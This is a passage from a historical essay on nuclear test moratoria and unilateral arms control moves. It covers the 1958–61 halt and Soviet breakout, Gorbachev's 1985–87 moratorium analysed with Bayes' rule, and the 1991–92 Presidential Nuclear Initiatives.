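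Even a low chance of being caught might have been enough to deter cheating. Khrushchev argued in 1959 that the mere possibility of an inspection visit would have a "sobering effect", and Herter told colleagues that spring that Washington needed only a reasonable level of deterrence. But conservative senators, whose votes a treaty needed, wanted near certainty of detection.

The two sides also disagreed about what inspectors were for. Eisenhower valued them partly as a way to get qualified observers into a closed country, so Soviet suspicions of espionage had some basis. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Washington could easily have mistaken his effort to hide that weakness for an effort to hide tests.

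### Extensions without a rule

Nobody built the 170 posts, so the first of Eisenhower's two conditions for renewing the halt was never met. In August 1959 he nevertheless extended the one-year halt by two months, to the end of the year, while he waited to see what talks with Khrushchev would bring. Time reported that he overruled the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which complained that the halt was holding up work on compact weapons with less fallout. The Soviet government replied that it would not test as long as the United States and Britain did not.

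Pressure to resume testing was growing in public too. That autumn Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that the country could not afford to fall behind and could test underground, according to Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate*. But when Vice President Richard Nixon met senior officials in December, he judged that announcing new tests would be awkward before a summit and a planned presidential visit to the Soviet Union.

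Eisenhower settled on a compromise, which he announced on 29 December in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959). The moratorium would expire on 31 December, and the United States would then consider itself "free to resume" testing. It promised only to announce any resumption in advance.

France tested its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. It had not joined the moratorium, but Moscow could now complain that a member of the Western alliance was collecting test data while the Soviet Union was not.

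The two sides nevertheless came close to a deal that spring. The United States proposed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones that caused a tremor below magnitude 4.75, the equivalent of roughly 20 kilotons. Khrushchev accepted on condition that both sides also stopped the smaller tests for four or five years without inspection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter halt. They left the number of inspections and the length of the halt for a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

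The pause lasted another sixteen months. Neither government had much hope of a treaty by then, but each expected that whoever tested first would be blamed, and fallout had made that blame damaging. Kennedy had promised during the 1960 campaign to honour any moratorium that Eisenhower left him. In April 1961 US intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union had probably not tested in secret, because being caught would do it too much political harm.

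This restraint weakened as relations got worse. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, Khrushchev renewed his threat to cut off Western access to West Berlin and refused to go above three inspections. Kennedy told congressional leaders afterwards that the main question was how to leave the talks so that the Soviets seemed responsible. A Gallup poll in July found that Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to the JFK Library. In early August Kennedy told the National Security Council that the country should resume testing "fairly soon".

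Kennedy's technical advisers saw no urgent need to resume testing. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that the United States would keep some lead for a while without it. Robert Komer, on the National Security Council staff, thought the military's case rested less on what the United States would gain from tests than on the growing risk that the Soviet Union was testing secretly. Even if both sides comply with an unverified pause, the fear of cheating grows over time, and neither side can show the other that it is unfounded.

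### Staying ready to test

Neither side stopped work on weapons. In December 1959 Eisenhower openly said that research, development and laboratory experiments would continue. He did not mention that in October he had approved experiments with a nuclear yield equivalent to less than one pound of TNT. It is unclear whether these experiments were meant to make weapons safer or to study muffling. McDonnell thinks they violated at least the spirit of the moratorium.

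The United States was still slow to restart. In July 1961 Kennedy ordered preparations for tests in 1962 at the earliest. In September he wanted a test larger than the first Soviet explosion, of roughly 100 to 150 kilotons. The Atomic Energy Commission could not arrange a large test in time, and the explosion of 15 September yielded only 2.6 kilotons. It was the first in a hastily assembled series with poor instruments. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962, partly because Kennedy hesitated for political reasons.

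There is much less evidence about Soviet preparations, but they must have begun while Soviet diplomats were still negotiating in Geneva. According to the JFK Library, the Soviet Union went on to carry out 31 tests in three months, and the bombs, instruments and crews for that many tests cannot be assembled in a few days.

### The breakout and what Moscow gained

A breakout is a sudden return to a restrained activity, often after secret preparation. The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume testing, and carried out the first test on 1 September. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once, so the detection lag, the time before a rival is confident enough to respond to cheating, was close to zero. But the United States had little ready to respond with.

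On 3 September Kennedy and the British Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning atmospheric tests without requiring inspectors. The Soviet Union kept testing. Kennedy ordered American tests after the third Soviet explosion, and later told his ambassador to the UN, "They had spit in our eye three times."

The Soviet Union's military reasons for resuming tests are easier to see than its reasons for proposing the halt. The halt had preserved an American lead. Igor Usatchev, a Soviet diplomat, complained that week that his country had conducted 70 tests and the United States over a hundred. The true American figure was closer to 200. McDonnell finds it puzzling that Moscow proposed a halt at all. Moscow may have hoped to stop other countries, above all West Germany, from getting the bomb. State Department analysts suggested in 1958 that it probably saw a test ban as a way to do that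 without giving up much.

American officials thought the Soviet Union wanted warheads that produced the same force from less material, warheads that could destroy incoming missiles, and a trigger for a very large bomb. On 30 October the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb ever tested, at 50 to 58 megatons depending on the estimate. Khrushchev probably also hoped to intimidate the West during the Berlin crisis.

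The Soviet test series did not overturn the military balance. In December 1961 American and British experts agreed that the United States was still ahead overall, but warned that the Soviet Union could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. The following April government analysts judged a Soviet technical breakthrough unlikely, but thought that Moscow had gained political and psychological advantages. In July Defense Secretary Robert McNamara still believed that a complete test ban would favour the United States. The United States could withstand the surprise because it started with a lead and could resume testing within months. A country that was behind, or that had let its laboratories run down, would have been in much more danger.

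The negotiators in Geneva spent years on how to catch a state that tested in secret, but the Soviet Union ended the pause by testing in the open. Inspections of suspicious tremors could not have prevented that. To get any warning, the Americans would have had to watch the preparations at Soviet test sites, which the experts' system was not designed to do.

### Two readings of the pause

Many American officials concluded from the moratorium that it was dangerous to trust the Soviet Union without inspection. John Trattner, who covered the talks for Voice of America, said in an interview for the ADST, which records the memories of American diplomats, that Moscow never meant to accept an effective ban and hoped to go on testing undetected. The claim about undetected testing is doubtful, given what the intelligence agencies concluded in April 1961. But the Soviet Union had used the talks as cover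 for its preparations, so it's understandable that people felt deceived.

In 1960 Eisenhower had been willing to accept an uninspected halt to small underground tests. In November 1961 Moscow proposed banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, with an open-ended moratorium underground until a control system existed, and Washington and London refused. Distrust was probably not the only reason, since they were also preparing their own atmospheric tests by then. The distrust also had limits. In his offer of 3 September, Kennedy was willing to do without inspectors where American instruments could detect a violation by themselves.

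The more favourable reading is that the pause laid the groundwork for the 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. Some of that groundwork does date from the pause. In early 1959 the Western governments stopped insisting that a test ban depend on wider disarmament, and in April Eisenhower first proposed a ban limited to the atmosphere. In 1962 James Goodby, an American official, wrote most of a limited treaty with his colleague Thomas Pickering. The Soviet Union rejected it that August, but accepted it with very minor changes in July 1963, after 12 days of negotiation.

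It is harder to credit the pause itself for the limited test ban of 1963. Goodby drafted his text and Project Vela produced its results after the moratorium had ended. Negotiators kept meeting in 1962 while both countries were testing, so the talks did not depend on the pause. Khrushchev refused any limited ban until the late spring of 1963, after he and Kennedy had been through the Cuban missile crisis. The moratorium may have made a world without tests easier to imagine, but I know of no document that shows either leader reasoning that way.

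The moratorium had stopped every kind of test, but the treaty allowed underground tests, which the two sides had spent years arguing about how to detect. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine.

### The safeguards of 1963

The Senate still had to approve the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, could probably have defeated it by testifying against it. In April 1963 they had argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing energetically in every environment. They agreed to support the treaty in return for four commitments, which became known as the safeguards. The government would run an extensive programme of underground tests, maintain modern weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and improve its ability to detect violations. The Senate approved the treaty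 in September by 80 votes to 19.

The third commitment, Safeguard C, addressed what had gone wrong in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready, with facilities in Nevada, Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. If the Soviet Union resumed testing again, the United States could follow without months of preparation. This readiness was close to Osgood's rule about keeping the ability to retaliate, and it made the treaty safer to sign.

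The safeguards also reduced what the treaty restrained. Weapons designers kept their laboratories and got a larger underground testing programme, so the arms race continued. Safeguard C, which kept the United States ready to resume atmospheric testing, cost between 1.6 and 3 billion dollars, or roughly 50 to 100 million dollars a year, before Congress ended it in 1993. The United States never used it to resume testing.

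## What makes a first move believed: the Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

The Soviet Union tested no nuclear weapons between August 1985 and February 1987, while the United States carried out more than 20 tests. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had become Soviet leader in March 1985, announced the halt and asked Washington to join it. He kept it going without a matching step from the United States, much as Osgood would have advised. Many American officials dismissed it as propaganda. Whether they were right depends on how much such a step should change a suspicious government's mind.

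### How far a step should change a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence comes in. To apply it here, suppose that a rival is either sincere, meaning that it wants both sides to stop, or insincere, meaning that it wants the other side to stop while it gains an advantage. Let p be the chance of sincerity that an observer assumes beforehand. A sincere rival would certainly take the step, and an insincere one would take it with probability q. After seeing the step, the observer should put the chance of sincerity at

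p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Among 100 rivals in this position, p = 0.2 means that 20 are sincere, and all 20 take the step. If the step would do an insincere rival little harm and q is 0.9, then 72 of the 80 insincere rivals take it too, and the share of sincere rivals among those who take it is 20 of 92, or about 0.22. If the step would hurt an insincere rival and q is 0.2, only 16 insincere rivals take it, and the sincere share rises to 20 of 36, or about 0.56.

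A small sacrifice hardly changes a suspicious observer's estimate, while a large one raises it to slightly better than even odds. The result also depends on the starting estimate, so two people can reason correctly about the same concession and still disagree. An official who begins at 0.05 reaches only 0.21 after the large sacrifice, about where the first observer stood after the small one.

Nobody can observe q directly, so officials have to guess it by asking how much a cheating state would lose by taking the step. Such a state loses little by halting tests if it has just finished a series, can resume whenever it likes and benefits from the publicity. It loses more the longer the other side goes on testing.

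### The offer

Relations between the superpowers had been improving slowly since the second half of 1984, and new arms talks opened in Geneva the day after Gorbachev took office. In April 1985 Moscow floated a halt to testing from 6 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*. On 10 June Gorbachev wrote privately to President Ronald Reagan, proposing that both countries stop testing "as soon as possible". Five weeks later Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's National Security Council staff, told his superior that Reagan had still not replied (Matlock, 1985, *Draft Presidential Letter to Gorbachev*).

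On 28 July a Soviet diplomat delivered a second private letter. Gorbachev now wrote that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear explosions on 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, whatever the United States did. He announced this publicly the next day, saying the halt would last until 1 January 1986 and promising to continue it after that if the United States stopped testing too. A Soviet diplomat, Safronchuk (1985), passed the statement to the United Nations in *Letter dated 30 July 1985 from the Acting Permanent Representative*.

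Gorbachev extended the halt even though the United States kept testing. He announced extensions in January 1986, together with a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000, and in May, in a speech about the Chernobyl reactor accident. The May extension ran out on 6 August, and he announced another on television twelve days later. He renewed the halt a last time in January 1987, then ended it after an American test in February.

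Gorbachev told *Time* that he wanted "to break the vicious circle" in which arms control was stuck. Bidgood and Revill point out that he had also made it easier to act alone by replacing experienced foreign policy officials with people who shared his views. But the Soviet documents suggest that his motives were mixed. A paper prepared for his 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik explained how limits on testing could hold back American work on directed-energy weapons and weapons in space.

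The two types in the Bayesian calculation are therefore too simple. Gorbachev could want both to end testing and to hinder an American programme that worried him. An American official who found evidence of the second motive might wrongly take it as disproof of the first.

### Why Washington refused

Some American objections were about Soviet honesty. Matlock recalled in his memoirs that many officials distrusted any unverified halt because Moscow had suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and that they were determined "never to be taken in again". In the calculation's terms, they started with a low p.

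Other doubts concerned how much the Soviet Union was giving up. In August 1985 Reagan told reporters that the Soviet Union had finished its tests, so a joint halt would prevent the United States from catching up. Some officials also believed that Moscow had tested unusually often just before the announcement. Bidgood and Revill report this belief without confirming it, but it was plausible, since the Soviet offer of 1958 had followed an intense series of tests.

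If the suspicion was right, the Soviet Union gave up almost nothing by halting its tests, and q was close to 1. But that could be true only for a while. In a reply drafted for Reagan in August 1985, held in the Reagan Library's *CHRON August 1985 (5)*, officials complained that the Soviet Union had just completed its "essential testing for 1985". By their reasoning, the tests for 1986 were still to be done, so the halt should have started to look like a sacrifice in January 1986, when Gorbachev first extended it, but the American answer stayed the same.

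The way Gorbachev made the offer also counted against him. Reagan's advisers called it a "grandstand call", and Matlock later explained that when Moscow did not expect an agreement, it usually made its proposal public the same day. A government that only wanted publicity would also do this, so the timing gave officials a reason to raise their estimate of q.

The complaint was only partly fair. Gorbachev had proposed a joint halt in his June letter, and Reagan had not answered the proposal. The State Department had also widely expected a Soviet announcement around the Hiroshima anniversary. The Americans behaved in much the same way. They had been preparing to invite Soviet experts to measure a test in Nevada, and when Gorbachev's letter arrived they rushed to publish the invitation first as "a counter to the Soviet ploy". The Soviet news agency TASS dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

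Gorbachev followed Osgood's rule about public announcements, but he lacked the kind of private understanding that had preceded Kennedy's speech in 1963. Bidgood and Revill advise governments to discuss a measure privately with the rival before announcing it. The first mover gives up very little by doing this, although it would probably not have been enough in 1985.

That is because the strongest American objection, that an equal halt would set back the United States more than the Soviet Union, had little to do with trust. The United States was midway through the nuclear modernisation programme Reagan had announced in 1981, which included a new bomber, the MX missile and nuclear cruise missiles for submarines. Soviet modernisation had started in the late 1970s and then slowed. According to Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, Moscow began only one new programme in the 1980s.

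Reagan was also committed to the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a defence against missiles, and had decided not to trade it away. Some of the proposed defences were lasers powered by a nuclear explosion, which scientists could develop only by testing. When reporters asked whether he would accept a total ban at the end of 1985, he said it would be fine "when we've completed ours", according to *Reagan not ready yet* (1985), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. In December he signed a directive stating that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons.

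No reassurance could have broken this deadlock, because Washington preferred testing to a joint halt.

In August 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, prepared a memorandum telling Reagan that Gorbachev's proposal was unacceptable but gave him an opportunity. A draft reply suggested that each leader name a representative to discuss testing in private. If Gorbachev refused, McFarlane noted, the United States would be in a stronger public position. It is unclear whether Reagan sent the reply.

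Gorbachev in turn rejected the American alternative of testing in front of observers. In a letter of 12 September (Reagan Library, *1985 Correspondence*), he wrote that such tests would be "nothing else but the same arms race", and argued that with so many weapons on both sides, a joint halt would not harm either country's security. The size of the arsenals explains how he could wait 19 months for an answer. It also made the halt less convincing, since a country with thousands of warheads risks little by pausing its tests.

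### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

American officials argued, among other things, that nobody could verify a test ban. After the Geneva summit of November 1985, Gorbachev said that a ban might include some form of international verification (Los Angeles Times, 1985). In 1986 a group of private scientists gave him a chance to demonstrate such verification.

On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation that also campaigned against nuclear testing, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. According to the NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986), the purpose was to show that verification was "not an obstacle" to a moratorium or a ban. The scientists also hoped to collect data that would improve estimates of the size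 of Soviet explosions.

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the NRDC, negotiated the agreement. The main figure on the Soviet side was Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who led a committee of Soviet scientists on arms control. American physicists had been talking to Velikhov since at least 1983 without realising how close he was to power. The physicist Frank von Hippel (2013) wrote that Velikhov belonged to Gorbachev's inner circle of advisers.

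Berger, Brune and colleagues report in *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* that a team from three American universities installed the first station near the test site in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July 1986. Although the project was private on the American side, the Soviet leadership formally approved it the same day. In its decision, *On building seismic stations* (1986), it told the Foreign Ministry to inform the Americans that the Soviet government supported the agreement and would help carry it out.

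A spokesman for the Soviet Academy told the Los Angeles Times (1986) that no foreigners had ever been allowed within 100 kilometres of the main test site. Cochran expected pairs of American scientists to take turns living near it. Khrushchev had haggled over two or three inspection visits a year, so letting foreigners live nearby was a much bigger change than skipping some tests, and it would have been uncomfortable for a government with something to hide.

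The American government was less welcoming. It did not openly oppose the agreement but doubted that a ban would follow. In the autumn it let Soviet seismologists come to the United States to help choose sites for the equipment, but would not let them see the sites, because they did not represent the Soviet government. The United States, which had complained about verification, was now refusing access while the Soviet Union granted it.

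### What the stations proved

The project showed that Soviet officials would accept foreign instruments and staff on their territory, which many in the West had doubted. It also showed that scientists from both countries could run a monitoring network together. In September 1987 a team of 14 Americans and their Soviet colleagues set off three large chemical explosions near the test site to check how sensitive the stations were and how well high-frequency waves travelled through the rock.

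The stations recorded no Soviet nuclear tests. The Soviet Union conducted none during the stations' first months. Before it resumed testing in February 1987, the scientists received orders to switch off their equipment for at least three days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. They received the same order before every Soviet test in the following weeks. In April, Jacob Scherr, a lawyer for the NRDC, told the paper that he expected another test within days because the order had just come again (*Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon*).

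The switch-off was a serious weakness for checking a limit on the size of explosions, because the instruments were off when there was something to measure. It mattered less for checking a complete halt. If the stations were running and recorded no explosion, that was evidence of restraint at that site, and a Soviet order to turn them off was itself a warning of a possible test.

But three stations around one known site could not rule out a secret test elsewhere in a very large country, perhaps in a cavity that muffled the explosion. The Soviet hosts also decided where the stations stood and when they ran, the usual problem with demonstrative verification. One of the American seismologists told the Los Angeles Times' *Seismology Experts* that he strongly suspected the Soviet side of having reasons "other than just scientific". He still thought the measurements were worth making, and he was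 probably right on both points.

### From expert meetings to ratified treaties

The dispute over the size of Soviet tests concerned the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the superpowers agreed not to test weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. The United States had not ratified the treaty. The Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit.

Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its tremor, and the conversion depends on the rock. The hard rock of eastern Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock of Nevada, so an analyst who relied on experience from Nevada would overestimate Soviet explosions. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union helped outside scientists correct for this. *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), by the Russian researchers Amramina and Pilipenko, credits the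 stations, together with the finding that the accusations were mistaken, with getting the stalled government talks moving.

The dates support only a weaker version of this claim. The two governments held the first of six meetings of testing experts in July 1986, the month the first station went up. The stations had produced almost no data by then, so their results cannot have started the talks, but Soviet willingness to host the stations may have helped. The Los Angeles Times' *It's Encouraging* noted that Moscow approved the expedition shortly before both governments agreed in principle to discuss verification.

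The expert meetings ended in July 1987. In September the two governments agreed to start full negotiations on testing, and in January 1988 their experts visited each other's test sites. In the Joint Verification Experiment later that year, each country measured one of the other's nuclear explosions at close range. Soviet scientists went to Nevada in August, and American scientists went to Kazakhstan in September.

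The Americans wanted to use a method that did not rely on distant tremors. They lowered a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushed and shortened the cable as it spread through the rock, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. The experiment gave both governments practice with the kind of measurement that an agreement on checking the 150-kiloton limit would need. In 1990 they ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and a companion treaty on explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, and both treaties entered into force that December.

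This succeeded on verification but restrained testing only modestly. Gorbachev had asked for an end to all tests, and the treaties still allowed underground tests ten times as large as the Hiroshima bomb. The result was much closer to what Reagan wanted. He had proposed visits to each other's test sites in a speech to the United Nations in September 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and his administration had concentrated on verifying the existing treaties ever since. The biggest change between 1985 and 1988 was in the Soviet position on foreign observers. The moratorium may have helped cause this change, because a government asking others to stop testing had a strong reason to answer the objection that nobody could check compliance.

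### Whose minds changed

Several historians think the moratorium did more than its immediate results suggest. Alan Collins argued that Moscow's persistence despite American refusals began to break down Western suspicion. Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman concluded that the moratorium improved the Soviet Union's image with the American public, with allied countries and with a few officials in the Reagan administration.

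Extending the earlier calculation suggests why the effect might have been so uneven. The table follows two imaginary observers through the same events. The values of q are guesses to illustrate the reasoning.

| Event | Chance that an insincere rival would do it (q) | Observer who starts at 0.20 | Observer who starts at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 1985 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Renewals while the United States tests | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.10 |
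| American scientists near the test site | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.19 |

The first observer now thinks Gorbachev is more likely sincere than not. The second still thinks he is probably insincere, even after nearly quadrupling the estimated chance that he is sincere. If officials who remembered 1961 resembled the second observer, the moratorium could change public opinion without changing policy.

The table also counts each renewal as fresh evidence, which a sceptic would reject. A government that had planned a long propaganda campaign would extend the halt anyway, so an observer would learn very little from later renewals. American government analysts took roughly this view of the August 1986 extension, judging in a paper held by the Reagan Library that Gorbachev's speech seemed designed mainly to appeal to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. Hosting the scientists in Kazakhstan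 is harder to explain as propaganda, because it also gave foreigners information.

In 1986, during the Soviet moratorium, the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for nuclear tests above one kiloton, though the vote did not stop American testing. Christopher Paine, who worked on the measure with Congressman Edward Markey, recalled in Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History* that the vote surprised even supporters of a test ban. He had designed the cut-off to be reciprocal so that opponents could not call it unilateral disarmament. That argument must have been easier to make while the Soviet Union was not testing. But Paine traces the measure to the American campaign for a nuclear freeze, which began before Gorbachev's moratorium.

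The moratorium therefore had some results while it lasted, since the expert meetings, the seismic stations and the House vote all date from those months. But it did not achieve its declared aim, a limit on American testing. Its influence on opinion is also hard to separate from that of Gorbachev's many other changes to Soviet foreign policy. In December 1987, for example, he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their countries' intermediate-range missiles, so people who trusted him more by then had many reasons to do so.

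Based on this case, Bidgood and Revill recommend steps that require a sacrifice and are hard to reverse, taken when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation. Gorbachev's halt was easy to reverse, and the Soviet Union did reverse it within weeks of an American test. He could have made it more convincing by closing the test site, but then he would have had nothing to threaten Washington with. He had even less control over the timing. The American weapons programme would need tests for years, and a first mover that waits for its rival to finish a programme may by then be restarting its own.

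## How moves are matched: the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–92

By the autumn of 1991 both superpowers had finished most of their big weapons programmes, and a dramatic first move was received very differently from Gorbachev's in 1985. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev agreed to most of it eight days later. After the Soviet Union broke up, Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, made a second exchange in January 1992. These announcements became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

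The initiatives mainly covered tactical nuclear weapons, such as artillery shells, mines, bombs and short-range missiles for use on the battlefield or at sea. Strategic weapons are the long-range ones that each side aimed at the other's homeland. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which limited strategic weapons, in July 1991, but no treaty limited tactical ones.

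### Three weeks in September

On 19 August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Gorbachev in Crimea and tried to seize power. Eight republics had been due to sign a treaty the next day that would have made the Soviet Union a looser confederation. The coup collapsed within three days. While it lasted, the US government did not know who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal, and American intelligence noticed "anomalies" involving the forces that operated the long-range missiles (Corin, *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*).

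The worry continued after the coup, because Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan looked likely to become independent with nuclear weapons on their soil. Koch's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (2018) reports that American officials were especially concerned about short-range warheads, which were small, easy to move and widely scattered.

In early September Bush told his advisers to draw up new proposals and announced the result three weeks later. They could work that quickly because others had already done much of the thinking. The staff of General Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, had recommended getting rid of nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and troublesome, and accurate conventional weapons had made them largely obsolete. Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, had wanted nuclear cruise missiles off ships since the mid-1980s.

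The resistance came mostly from civilians at the Pentagon. Paul Wolfowitz's policy staff had strongly opposed giving up the artillery shells, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney thought that weapons based near the front reassured allies. But Bush clearly meant to go ahead, and Cheney's department went along.

Accounts differ on who wanted the deepest cuts. Corin writes that Bush went further than either Scowcroft or the military chiefs had advocated. But Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, report that the chiefs' package would have eliminated every tactical weapon at sea, and that Cheney's civilian officials insisted on keeping many of the cruise missile warheads in storage. The two accounts may describe different stages of the work.

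The planners told very few people, leaving out the State Department until the last moment and allied governments until the day of the announcement. On the morning of 27 September James Collins, the senior American diplomat in Moscow, briefed Gorbachev and seems to have given him a written summary. Bush then telephoned Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany. According to Bidgood and Revill, Bush had never discussed an arms control initiative with Yeltsin before. Gorbachev was cautious but positive, and agreed that Bush could publicly express optimism about the Soviet response.

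Bush gave Gorbachev only hours' notice, less than Gorbachev had given Reagan in 1985, so the amount of notice can't explain why the two offers fared differently. Unlike Gorbachev, Bush talked with the other leader and asked for his reaction before announcing his offer.

That evening he announced the cuts on television and said that the United States would carry them out whether or not Moscow answered. He needed Soviet agreement only for the talks he proposed and for a deal to eliminate land-based missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target.

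### The reply and the second round

An American delegation flew to Moscow to explain the offer and press for a favourable reply. Soon after it arrived at midday on 5 October, the Soviet Foreign Ministry handed the delegation's leader a copy of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. Koch writes that the reply was faster, broader and more positive than even the most optimistic American official would have predicted.

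Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, Anatoly Chernyaev, recorded that many senior Soviet political and military officials doubted that the American offer was genuine, and that Gorbachev's side had to persuade them. Officials also seriously considered giving up all the nuclear weapons carried by long-range bombers, but the defence minister, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, a former air force officer, rejected the idea.

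Gorbachev resigned on 25 December, as the Soviet Union dissolved. Bush announced further cuts, all of them to strategic forces, in his State of the Union address on 28 January 1992. Yeltsin, who had apparently received more warning than Gorbachev had in September, gave a detailed response the next day. He repeated most of Gorbachev's promises, and where Gorbachev had promised to destroy "some" or a "portion" of a type of weapon, Yeltsin specified a fraction.

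The table combines both rounds. Both sides used the phrase "central storage" for depots where the weapons would go after leaving their units.

| Weapons | United States | Soviet Union, then Russia | Proposals not taken up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells, short-range missile warheads, nuclear mines | Destroy all | Destroy all | |
| Air defence warheads | No pledge | Move to central storage and destroy half | Bush asked Moscow to destroy all of them |
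| Tactical weapons at sea and on land-based naval aircraft | Remove all, destroy about half and store the rest | Remove all, destroy a third of the sea-based warheads and store the rest | Gorbachev offered to destroy all of them if the United States did too |
| Other tactical weapons carried by aircraft | Cancel a planned missile; NATO separately cut its bombs in Europe | Destroy half | Gorbachev and Yeltsin offered to put all of them in central storage if the United States did too |
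| Strategic bombers | Take off alert; stop building the B-2 at 20 aircraft | Take off alert; stop building two types | Yeltsin proposed that neither side produce new types of air-launched cruise missile |
| Long-range missiles on land | Take those due for elimination under START off alert; cancel mobile missiles | Take 503 off alert; cancel a small mobile missile; keep missiles on rails in their bases | Bush asked Moscow to keep all mobile missiles in their bases, including those on trucks |
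| Missile submarines | Stop making a new warhead for their missiles | Retire three more submarines; reduce patrols | Yeltsin proposed that both sides end combat patrols |
| Nuclear tests | No pledge | Stop for one year | Yeltsin proposed negotiations on further limits |

Some of the rejected proposals were never likely to succeed. Putting all tactical aircraft weapons into central storage would have meant removing American bombs from Europe, which Washington and most of its allies would not accept. Koch thinks Gorbachev expected this proposal to fail. The Bush administration also ignored Gorbachev's call for all nuclear powers to promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and did not follow up his proposal to stop producing material for warheads. It was also reluctant to stop nuclear testing, but Congress imposed an American halt in 1992, partly in response to the Soviet one.

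Both governments were willing to act alone on weapons they could easily spare. But when Bush offered to give up the Peacekeeper, the most modern American land-based missile, and about a third of the warheads on submarines, he wanted a treaty in return. That treaty, START II, was ready within a year but never entered into force. The unilateral steps stopped at roughly the point where a mistake could have had serious consequences, whereas Osgood had imagined them growing as trust grew.

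### Why the answer came in eight days

Concern about control over Soviet warheads was probably Washington's most urgent reason for the initiatives, and may have been Moscow's too. At the end of the USSR, there were 3,429 strategic warheads in republics other than Russia, not counting tactical weapons (National Security Archive, *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*, 2016). Sokov and Potter call control over tactical weapons in Central Asia and the Caucasus a "paramount concern" for Moscow, and mention a foiled attempt by a political movement in Azerbaijan to seize nuclear weapons. Bidgood and Revill, however, say it is unclear whether such fears influenced the Soviet reply.

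Koch suggests that an American offer could have made the republics more willing to send their tactical weapons to Russia. A republic might hesitate if the weapons would simply enlarge the Russian arsenal. It would object less if Moscow had promised to destroy them, and less still if the Americans were destroying theirs. If so, Gorbachev needed the exchange to be reciprocal for reasons that had little to do with the United States.

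According to World History Commons' summary of a CIA analysis from November 1991, the agency thought Gorbachev answered so quickly and broadly mainly to impress Washington, because the coup had damaged his standing as a leader.

Money mattered to both governments. The American budget deficit was about 200 billion dollars and growing, and Bush asked his advisers whether they could save anything on the military. A Soviet official, Vitaly Kataev, calculated that Gorbachev's measures would save about 11 billion roubles, or some 263 million dollars. He did so on 16 October, eleven days after Gorbachev's speech, so his figure cannot have influenced the decision, but the economic crisis was already obvious.

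Relations were also much better than in 1985. The two governments had cooperated against Iraq after its invasion of Kuwait, finished destroying their intermediate-range missiles in May 1991 and signed START in July. Bush's initiatives also took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier (National Security Archive, 2016).

Above all, neither side was giving up much that it wanted. The US Navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off surface ships. Earlier in September the Senate had voted against funding two mobile missiles and a new short-range missile for bombers, and Bush cancelled all three. German and South Korean opinion was turning against the American weapons based there. Like Gorbachev's test halt, such small concessions should not have convinced a suspicious rival, so Chernyaev's doubters had a point. Moscow agreed anyway, which suggests it needed little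 convincing because the cuts suited it whatever Bush's motives were.

Bidgood and Revill advise first movers to act when both sides are at similar stages of modernisation, a lesson they draw partly from comparing 1991 with 1985. By 1991 the American build-up that had stood in Gorbachev's way was nearly over, and the Soviet Union seems to have had no new strategic missiles or bombers in development. Gorbachev cancelled two missile projects in his reply, which seems to conflict with that last claim, but the projects may not have been far along.

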